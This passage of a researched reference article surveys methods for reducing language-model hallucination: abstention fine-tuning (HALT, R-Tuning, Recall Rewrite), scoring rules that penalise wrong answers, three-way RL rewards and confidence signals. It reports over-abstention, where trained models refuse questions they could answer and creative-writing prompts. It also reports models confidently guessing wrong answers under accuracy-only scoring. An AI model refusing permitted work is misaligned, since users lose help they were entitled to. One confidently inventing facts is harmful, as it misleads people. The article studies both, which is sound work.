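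Gekhman and colleagues also tried that. In a training set where the model didn't know the answers to half the questions, they replaced those answers with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, while the ordinary version answered everything and got 43.0% right. Per 100 questions, right answers fell from 43 to about 36 and wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22.

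### Labels for whole questions

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known recipe of this kind. The base model answers each training question once. The developer then adds "I am sure" to the training example if the answer matches the reference, or "I am unsure" if it doesn't. In the main version, the example keeps the correct answer in both cases. At test time, the model answers first and then completes a sentence about whether it is sure, which gives a confidence signal.

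This design has two weaknesses. A single answer can be a lucky guess, and the model still trains on correct answers it did not know, the practice Schulman warned about. Later users have changed the second practice. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) adopts R-Tuning because of its "broad adoption", but trains the model to refuse, with a reply such as "I don't know", when the question is beyond its knowledge.

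Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) dealt with lucky guesses in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* by sampling ten answers from the model to each trivia question. In their main "IDK" dataset, a question counts as known only if all ten are right. The model is then trained to give one of its own correct answers to known questions and a fixed refusal sentence to all others.

Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on this dataset made it very cautious. It answered about 35% of the test questions and got 83% of those right. By the ten-out-of-ten standard, it knew the answers to 45% of the questions, but it declined to answer about 43% of those, or 19% of all questions.

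Cheng and colleagues reduced this over-abstention by further training the model on pairs of better and worse responses. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 29% to 39%, while the share correctly declined fell from 46% to 39%. Their main score, the "truthful rate", is the sum of these shares and rose from 75% to 78%. It favors cautious models, because a refusal counts as truthful even when the model would have answered correctly nine times in ten.

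### HALT, fragment by fragment

A long answer can mix true and false statements, so *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) labels each fragment of an answer as correct or incorrect, instead of labeling whole questions, and trains the model on the correct fragments.

HALT gives the base model four worked examples and has it write its own answer to the training prompt. A program splits the answer into fragments, and a larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks them against reference material. HALT treats the facts in a biography as independent, so it deletes the wrong ones and keeps the rest. In mathematics, medicine and programming, it treats each step as depending on those before it, so it keeps everything before the first error and replaces the rest with "Unsure from here".

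For the Peano biography in the previous section, the checker would receive his full Wikipedia article and one fragment at a time, and label each fragment "True" or "False". The claim about the incompleteness proof would be removed, and probably the one about chess too, because the checker has no label for claims the article doesn't mention. The training target would then list four facts: Peano was Italian, was a mathematician, was born in 1858 and taught in Turin. If no claims remained, the target would be "Unsure from here" alone.

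The birth year stays in, although the model gave it in only three samples out of ten. HALT has a partial defence against such luck. It samples five answers to each prompt, ranks them by the share of correct fragments and builds the target from one of them. Choosing a worse answer gives a more cautious model. For the saint Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious setting left one fact, the date of his death, and the least cautious left four. (The formula in the paper and its description of the experiments disagree by one place on which of the five answers each setting uses.)

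Now suppose the task is to write a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the model produces this:

```
numbers = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
total = 0
for n in numbers:
    if n % 2 == 1:
        total += n
print(total)
```

The fourth line picks out the odd numbers, because it tests for a remainder of 1 after division by two. HALT keeps the first three lines, adds "Unsure from here" and removes the rest, even though the last two lines are correct.

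The experiments covered four models (Llama 3 8B and 70B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) and four kinds of task: Wikipedia-style biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems. *Correctness* is the share of fragments in the model's answer that are right. *Completeness* is the number of right fragments divided by the number a full answer needs. In the main result, one Llama 3 70B model trained on all four kinds of task at the most cautious setting averaged 87% correctness, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning.

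The paper gives three figures for how complete the model's answers remained. The abstract reports that the model kept 53% of the completeness of standard fine-tuning, the introduction mentions 51% completeness, and the results section reports an average completeness of 25%. The 53% and 25% figures are consistent if 25% is the absolute level and 53% is relative to the standard model, whose completeness would then be about 47%. The 51% is probably another version of the relative figure, since it is far too high to be the absolute one.

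On that reading, for every 100 fragments that full answers would need, the standard model gives roughly 47 right and 45 wrong, and the HALT model gives 25 right and 4 wrong. These numbers are rough because they combine averages from four quite different tasks. For a medical question, giving up correct fragments to avoid wrong ones may well be worthwhile. But a reader of the biographies cannot see that anything is missing, because HALT deletes wrong facts without indicating where.

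### Why programs are harder

The gains were less clear in programming. The table gives F1 scores for the programming problems, which combine correctness and completeness. The first two columns of scores measure completeness against a full solution, and the last two measure it against the number of correct lines the base model could produce.

| Model | Standard, full solution | HALT, full solution | Standard, within ability | HALT, within ability |
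|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.85 |

HALT kept the models closer to what they could do, but only Gemma came clearly closer to a full solution. Training on whole-question labels, following Cheng and colleagues, did far worse, scoring between 0.01 and 0.19 against a full solution. A language model also compared answers from a moderately cautious HALT version of Llama 3 70B with those from the base model. Leaving out ties, it chose the HALT version's answer for 66% of the biographies but only 42% of the programming problems.

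Part of the difficulty is in the labels. The researchers checked 300 responses of each kind by hand and counted the checker's mistakes:

| Task | Fragments per response | Mislabelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 9.58 | 0.27 | 3% |
| Medical questions | 5.26 | 0.41 | 8% |
| Mathematics | 5.54 | 0.63 | 11% |
| Programming | 7.85 | 1.14 | 15% |

A claim about Peano is right or wrong regardless of the next sentence, and a mistake by the checker affects only that claim. In a program, the checker has to find the first wrong line, and if it picks the wrong one, it mislabels every line between its pick and the actual first error. The checker compares the program with a reference solution instead of running it, and a correct program can look quite different from the reference.

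Sometimes an error can't be traced to a single line. Suppose a program starts a counter at 1 and prints it at the end, and the result is one too high. The programmer could start the counter at 0 or subtract one before printing, so either line could be called the error. Other programs fail because a line is missing, such as one that handles an empty list. Testing a program would show that it fails, but not necessarily where.

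Even with perfect labels, cutting a program short can stop it from running. In the example, the three lines that HALT keeps are all correct, so they score 100% for correctness and 50% for completeness, with an F1 of 67%. The original program scores 50% on all three measures, because HALT counts everything after the first error as wrong. Yet the original needs only one character changed, whereas Python will not run the shortened version because its loop is empty. Four true facts about Peano, by contrast, are still useful without the fifth. HALT's scores count lines, so they are a weak measure of functional correctness, which is whether a program meets its specification.

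A variant called Add-On HALT suits programmers better. It keeps the whole response and marks everything from the first error onwards as uncertain, so a programmer could start checking at the marked line. With Llama 3 70B, the unmarked parts were about as reliable as ordinary HALT output, and the full responses were about as complete as those of a standard model.

### Flagging doubtful claims or removing them

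Uncertainty-aware tuning, or UNIT, applies a similar idea to prose. In *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) leave each training answer unchanged and add a list of the claims the model seems unsure of. They score each claim's confidence using the probability the model gives it in context, and flag the quarter with the lowest scores. After training, the model writes its answer and then its own list of claims it is unsure of.

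Simply deleting the doubtful claims made Llama 3.1 8B more truthful, but a judge told to ignore truthfulness rated it less helpful, which is why UNIT takes a different approach. With UNIT, neither the truthfulness nor the helpfulness of the main answer changed significantly.

The lists were not much use. Wu and colleagues averaged the share of false claims that the model flagged and the share of true claims that it did not flag, so chance is 50%. The result was between 50.5% and 54.7% across their tests, and a reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss many of the errors. The model had learned to imitate the confidence signal moderately well, reaching about 70% on the equivalent measure in many of the tests. The larger problem was the signal itself, which separated true claims from false ones with an accuracy of only about 62% even at the best threshold.

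Recall Rewrite, described in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), tests what the base model knows by asking it questions instead of relying on its token probabilities. The method splits a human-written answer into claims. For each factual claim, another model writes five questions meant to elicit it, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get one that contradicts it. A rewriting model then removes the unknown claims, or replaces the answer with a refusal if too little is left.

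They applied this to 3,468 training examples and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the result. On 500 biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 36% with standard fine-tuning to 56%. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The FActScore rose from 34% to 76%, mostly because this version of the score counts refusals as fully supported.

Becker and colleagues also compared other ways of building the training set. Using the base model's own answers without checking them did not help, with 34% of claims supported. Checking those answers against Wikipedia first, which resembles HALT's treatment of biographies, gave 42%. Filtering by the same confidence signal as UNIT gave 45%.

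In a more controlled test, they held the number of refusals in the training data at 302 and changed only the share of known claims in the other answers. When all the factual claims were known, the model refused 214 of the 500 biographies, and 52% of the claims in the rest were supported. When half were known, it refused 13, and 40% of the claims in the rest were supported. When none were known, it refused 4, and 39% were supported. The same 302 refusals had very different effects, which fits Kang and colleagues' account. If a model is trained on refusals for some unfamiliar material and confident answers for the rest, it has no clear boundary to learn. The result suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, though it comes from one small model and one dataset.

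### New subjects and old labels

A developer cannot label every subject, so the model must also learn to abstain on questions unlike those in its training. Zhang, Diao and colleagues measured this with average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subjects outside the training set, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lost in two. The gains were largest for the biggest model, LLaMA 13B, at 10 and 13 points.

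Cheng and colleagues trained on one set of trivia questions and tested on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The truthful rate was 61% when they only instructed the model to say when it didn't know, 70% after fine-tuning and 72% with their best method. These gains are weak evidence of transfer, because the model could not reliably answer 75% of the questions, and a model that refused everything would therefore have scored 75%, higher than all three. The fine-tuned model also declined 98% of questions about invented creatures and objects, but that test has the same problem, since refusing was always right.

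Recall Rewrite transferred from general instructions to biographies, but it also made the model too cautious elsewhere. In one test that mixed ordinary questions with questions about things that do not exist, the model declined 79% of the impossible ones, up from 51% with standard fine-tuning. The reported precision implies that it also declined about 47% of the ordinary ones, up from 24%. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because a model with four billion parameters does not know the answer to every ordinary question. The model also refused 30 prompts in an instruction-following test, which is harder to defend because most of them asked for creative writing. HALT's combined model has not been tested this way, since its test questions came from the same four datasets as its training examples.

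The labels also belong to one model. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on labels made for two other models of the same size:

| Source of labels | Right answers | Correctly declined | Declined but known | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat itself | 28.6% | 46.2% | 19.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.4% | 50.7% | 27.7% | 3.3% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 8.9% | 53.1% | 36.4% | 1.7% |

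With Baichuan's labels, the model lost more than two thirds of its right answers. This is partly because the borrowed datasets contained more refusals, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of labelling the wrong questions. But it does show how many right answers a developer could lose by reusing another model's labels.

A new version of the same model needs new labels too. Fine-tuning can itself make a model forget facts, so the labels may start to go out of date during the training that uses them. Making new ones takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million answers to label their dataset for a single model, and its questions had one-line answers that a program could check by matching text.

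## Test scores and rewards that make guessing or abstaining pay

Fine-tuning on labels shows a model when to decline. A developer can instead score the model's replies and let it learn from the scores when to decline. This only works if the scoring makes declining worthwhile, which most tests of language models don't do.

### The price of a wrong answer

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering has the higher average score whenever p is above 0. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average.

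Now suppose that a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, where p is the chance of being right. This is more than 0 only if p is greater than the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A developer who wants answers only when p exceeds t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t).

With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% it would earn 0.2 points and should answer. The developer can get the same result without negative scores by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and the threshold, 0.75, for abstaining. At 60%, answering would then earn 0.6 points on average and abstaining 0.75.

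The first section described a model that got 60 of 100 questions right when it answered them all, and got 55 right and 15 wrong when it declined 30. Its total score depends on the penalty:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Answers everything | Declines 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −80 |

Declining raises the score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds a fifth of a point, because only a sixth of the withheld answers would have been right. With a penalty of 9 points, even the cautious version scores lower than a model that declines every question, which scores 0.

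A penalty gives the model a reason to abstain, but the model must estimate p accurately to know when to do so. If it puts its chance of being right at 80% when the true figure is 60%, it will answer and lose 0.6 points on average.

### Errors that start in pretraining

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that pretraining creates hallucinations and that tests which reward guessing make them persist. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI. In November 2025 the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None mentioned the Production Guild of Great Britain or answered "I don't know".

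One might blame such answers on false statements in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that a model would make errors even if every training statement were true, because producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half random false ones, that a program has to sort. Any language model can do the sorting. The program labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements, and labels it false otherwise. Their first theorem connects the two tasks:

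share of false output ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, which is usually tiny compared with |E|. To get δ, add up the probabilities that the model gives to all statements above the cut-off, and compare the total with how often those statements occur in the training distribution. The difference is δ.

The factor of two comes from the mixture, where each false statement has a share of 1/(2|E|). The program accepts a false statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. For valid statements that the program rejects, the argument uses δ. If δ is small, the model produces statements below the cut-off about as often as the training distribution does. Very few of the model's statements below the cut-off can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each one there has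 a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be false.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training data. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the program rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half the mixture. The theorem then implies that at least 1 − 1/364 of the model's output is false, or about 99.7%, which matches how often a random date is wrong.

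Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This form compares the model's text with the training text, whereas calibration elsewhere in this reference compares confidence with accuracy. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if δ were large, the developer could fit the training text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

The theorem shows that a model can't both imitate its training text closely and avoid errors about facts it could not have learned. It does not show that hallucination is inevitable in a finished chatbot, since a model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements. Such a model is consistent with the theorem because its δ is large.

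### Facts that appear once

Another theorem estimates how many facts a model will lack, which the birthday example does not show. The estimate uses the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The theorem builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample misses.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions concern people whose birthdays come up only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further mentions would concern people whose birthdays have not come up at all. The model may well have memorised the 200 dates it saw once, but their number indicates how many others are missing.

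According to the theorem, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the singleton rate, here 20%, minus δ and some terms that shrink as the data and the number of possible wrong answers grow. The theorem also shows that a calibrated model can get close to this minimum. The minimum applies even if the training text includes examples of "I don't know". Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

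Unlike Bouyamourn's theorem, discussed earlier, which shows only that errors are possible, this one gives an error rate that researchers can test. Kalai and colleagues cite later work that largely supports the relationship. However, the theorem assumes that facts are random and independent, that each can be stated in only one way, and that users ask about the same things the training text covers. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

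The singleton rate can't explain every invented fact. Language models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places, including web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such information badly. Their clearest example is the *trigram model* of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the two before it. To complete "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both. It must therefore be wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", however much text it was trained on.

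### How popular benchmarks score "I don't know"

Later training reduces these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it has not removed more of them because developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks reward guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* summarises the argument for general readers, including the example of a chatbot that gave three different wrong titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation.

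To see how common such scoring was, the researchers examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards in mid-2025. They included the multiple-choice tests MMLU-Pro and GPQA, a set of competition maths problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 difficult academic questions. Only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale, gave any credit for uncertainty, and it gave little. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4 points and a fair reply that contains errors or hallucinations should get 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score less than a partly invented answer.

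The survey also covered SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix 2,294 real software problems. SWE-bench gives a broken fix the same score as a reply that expresses uncertainty.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only wrong answers and stated 0% confidence in each would be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues add that many users would ignore the stated confidence.

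Ten benchmarks are a small sample, although these were among the most influential. Some newer scores penalise guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) bases 10% of its Intelligence Index, a combined score for comparing models, on accuracy in a test called AA-Omniscience, and another 5% on "non-hallucination" in the same test. If non-hallucination means 100% minus the firm's hallucination rate, the model in the running example would earn 6 index points from this test by answering everything and about 8.8 by declining to answer 30 questions. Abstaining would raise its score, although the test counts for only 15% of the index.

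### Telling the model the rules

Penalties are hard to set because nobody can say in general how bad a wrong answer is. Inventing the meaning of an acronym is usually less serious than inventing the weight limit of a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they give no numbers. A common choice is to subtract one point for each error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question.

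Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. One prompt might say that abstaining gets 75% of the credit, and another that only right answers count, so the model should give its best guess. A model can then abstain when unsure under the first rule and guess under the second. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules because they doubt that separate hallucination tests can outweigh the main benchmark scores.

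They tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two OpenAI models show how much the instructions matter:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

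On the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. When both models are told that wrong answers carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Guessing gave it about 6 more right answers and 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. If its other answers stayed the same, fewer than one in ten of the answers it had been withholding were right, so most of its abstentions were justified.

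### A test of whether scores favour caution

The other experiment asked whether a developer looking at the scores would adopt a method that reduces hallucination. The method generates two answers to each question and asks the same model whether they agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran it on four models in February 2026. These are the results when the question did not mention scoring:

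| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting one rounded score from another, so they may be a point out.)

The method cut errors by a third to two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it for all four models. With an open rubric, the method raised every model's score, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9 points.

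At a penalty of 0, abstaining has no benefit, so the researchers changed the method and had the model pick the better of its two answers. That change accounts for the small accuracy gains of one or two points, so the gains don't show that abstaining no longer reduced the number of right answers. At a penalty of 1, the method improved every score even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so much of the incentive comes from penalising errors at all.

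Stating the penalty in the prompt did raise average scores when the penalty was 1 and there was no consistency check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. The instruction to guess also raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%, which suggests that it had been abstaining on a fair number of questions it could have answered correctly.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models had negative scores without the check and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers were right, although the prompt in effect required the model to be more than 75% sure before answering. The models nearly always abstained more when the threshold rose, but they overestimated how often they were right and still answered too many questions.

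Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many right answers to keep errors low, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. A scoring rule can make withholding them worthwhile, but the model needs a better confidence signal to keep errors equally low while withholding fewer right answers.

Penalising errors is an old idea, as the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* pointed out when an early version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues appeared. Kalai and colleagues trace it to Chow's work in 1970. Their contributions are the link to pretraining and the proposal to put the penalty rule in the prompt. They concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so ordinary tests are closer to everyday use. Dividing replies into right, wrong and abstaining also ignores a hedged reply such as "I would guess Turin",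 which may be the most useful one.

The claim that benchmark scoring has kept language models hallucinating is the least tested part of the argument. The experiments show which method would score highest under each scoring rule, but no developer trained two versions of a model to compete under different rules. The claim is a plausible account of how companies behave, but confirming it would require evidence about their decisions.

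### Rewards during training

The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, the approach Schulman and Goldberg favoured. Each model is scored on its own outputs, so nobody has to know in advance which questions it can answer correctly.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each question. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes eight replies: one right, five wrong and two "I don't know". If only right answers earn a point, the average is 0.125. The "I don't know" replies score zero, the same as the wrong answers, so training makes both less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain less, even though it was wrong in five of its six attempts to answer.

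A *three-way reward* gives abstaining a different score from a wrong answer. If a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1, the average for the same eight replies is −0.5. "I don't know" is now above the average, so it becomes more likely. The right answer also becomes more likely, which may help the model learn it. In general, "I don't know" scores above the average when the share of right answers among the attempts is below the threshold t. The calculation uses the model's actual success rate on the question, so overconfidence does not distort it.

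That success rate is available only for the training questions. For a new question, the model has to rely on whatever internal signs of ignorance it has learned to use. If those signs are weak, the reward can push it towards answering everything or declining everything. If the model would get 30% of the training questions right and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, answering everything scores −0.4 per question, declining everything scores 0, and perfect judgement would score 0.3. Declining everything therefore achieves more than half of the possible improvement over answering everything, without requiring any judgement. A smaller penalty or easier questions would reduce the risk of over-abstention but would also do less to discourage guessing.

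A more basic obstacle, the *cold start*, is that reinforcement learning can only reward replies the model produces, so a model that never abstains will not start to. If a model says "I don't know" once in 1,000 replies, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight replies will include it. When all eight replies to a question are wrong, they all score −1 and none is above the average, so the model learns nothing from that question. It may need thousands of questions before it starts to abstain more often.

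One way around this is to start with supervised fine-tuning on examples of "I don't know", as in the previous section. Another is to tell the model in the prompt that it may abstain, since the SimpleQA models abstained more often when the prompt made it worthwhile. A model can also get stuck declining every question, because it no longer produces right answers for the reward to reinforce.

Like other abstention training, a fixed reward builds one threshold into the model. Open rubrics suggest that a developer could instead vary the stated penalty from one training question to the next and score each reply accordingly, so that the model learns to adjust its threshold. The overconfidence on SimpleQA is a reason to doubt that the model would then apply a penalty sensibly in subjects outside its training.

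In AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues also found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. This may be because developers usually train reasoning by rewarding only correct final answers to problems that have one, so abstaining seldom increases the reward. However, the tested models are no longer current, and the benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge.

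### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures this more directly, with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The main score, on a scale from −100 to 100, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives 0 for abstaining, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above 0.

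The test uses the narrow "hallucination rate" from the first section. This is the share of questions with a wrong answer among those the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 50% does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's models had much lower rates. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Carbon also answered 58% of the questions correctly, 10 points more than Argon.

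In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest main score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. These figures imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 57%. It guesses on most of the questions it can't answer, but those are only about 21% of the total.

Which of these models is best depends on how serious an error is. The last three columns below give the score per 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer. The firm published the scores for a penalty of 1, and the others follow from the shares of right and wrong answers.

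| Model | Right | Wrong | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65.3% | about 17.3% | 48 | 13 | −90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.6% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2.1% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

With a penalty of 1, Fable is clearly ahead. With a penalty of 3, it ties with the two Gemini models to within rounding error. With a penalty of 9, Argon is best, although it answers the fewest questions correctly, and both Claude models do worse than a model that always abstains. The comparison is somewhat unfair to them because they might have declined more questions if the test had stated these penalties.

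That effect can be large. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate, calculated in the same way from the SimpleQA results, was 25% when it received only the question and 98% when the prompt included an instruction to guess. The model's stored knowledge was the same in both cases. A hallucination rate therefore reflects a model's policy on guessing under particular instructions at least as much as its ability to recognise what it doesn't know. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on AA-Omniscience, at 8%. Like the small models in PhantomBench, it may simply decline to answer many questions.

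Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also rises with the effort setting, from 4% at medium to 11% at high. More reasoning may lead the model to settle on an answer more often, which would be consistent with AbstentionBench, but one model is weak evidence.

Some evidence suggests that developers can reduce guessing without losing right answers. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a drop in guessing from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. Kalai and colleagues would hope to see this result once guessing is penalized. But the two models differ in many respects, and the benchmark may not have contributed to the drop. Later figures aren't directly comparable with these because the firm revised the test, removing questions that had become too easy.

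OpenAI's own figures for those two models are very different. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed that figure to 2% and the one for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Both companies' measurements show the newer model doing better, but a reader who compared OpenAI's 2% for Astra with Artificial Analysis's 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon would rank the two models in the wrong order, at least on AA-Omniscience.

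## Confidence signals read from a model's outputs and internals

Researchers have tried four main kinds of confidence signal for finding answers that are probably wrong. Some use only the model's outputs, while others use its *hidden states* (also called activations), the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token.

| Signal | Takes in | Computes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
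| Token probabilities | one answer and the probability of each token in it | an average over the tokens | the difference between doubt about a fact and doubt about its wording |
| The model's own judgement | the question, sometimes with a proposed answer | a probability or a stated percentage | errors that the model still accepts when it checks |
| Repeated answers | several answers to the same question | how much their meanings differ | errors that the model makes every time |
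| Probes | hidden states, plus labelled examples for training | a score from a small classifier | errors unlike those in the training examples |

### Token probabilities

A common way to combine the probabilities is *perplexity*, the basic signal in work by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pₜ)

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the model's probability for token t given the question and the tokens before it. Perplexity is 1 if every token has a probability of 100%, and it rises as the probabilities fall.

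Averaging over tokens keeps a long answer from looking doubtful just because it is long, but it can hide doubt about the one token that matters. In the invented Peano example, the model gave his birth year as 1858 in three samples out of ten. If it answers with only the year, as a single token with a probability of 0.3, the perplexity is 3.3. If it writes a whole sentence with seven other tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, the perplexity drops to 1.17, although the model is no more certain of the year.

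### Asking the model: the 2022 experiments

Much of the later research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which mainly studied Anthropic base models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

The first signal, *P(True)*, comes from having a model judge its own answer. After the model answers a question, a second prompt shows it the question and its answer and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A). The tests covered trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, missing words in stories and short Python programs. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers overall, and the gap grew with model size.

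The percentages themselves were reliable only when the prompt included worked examples from the same test. With a fixed prompt, the largest model gave almost all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 50%. Showing the model five of its own answers before asking about one of them helped, though less for programs and word problems than for short answers. Models of every size were also better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, because a model's own mistakes are ones it already rates as plausible.

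The other signal, *P(IK)*, short for "I know", judges a question before the model answers it. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each training question 30 times. They then added a small output layer and trained it, together with the rest of the model, to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. (They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gain.)

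P(IK) worked well on the kind of question it was trained on and less well on other kinds. The table gives the AUC for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the 30 answers were right.

| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
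| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

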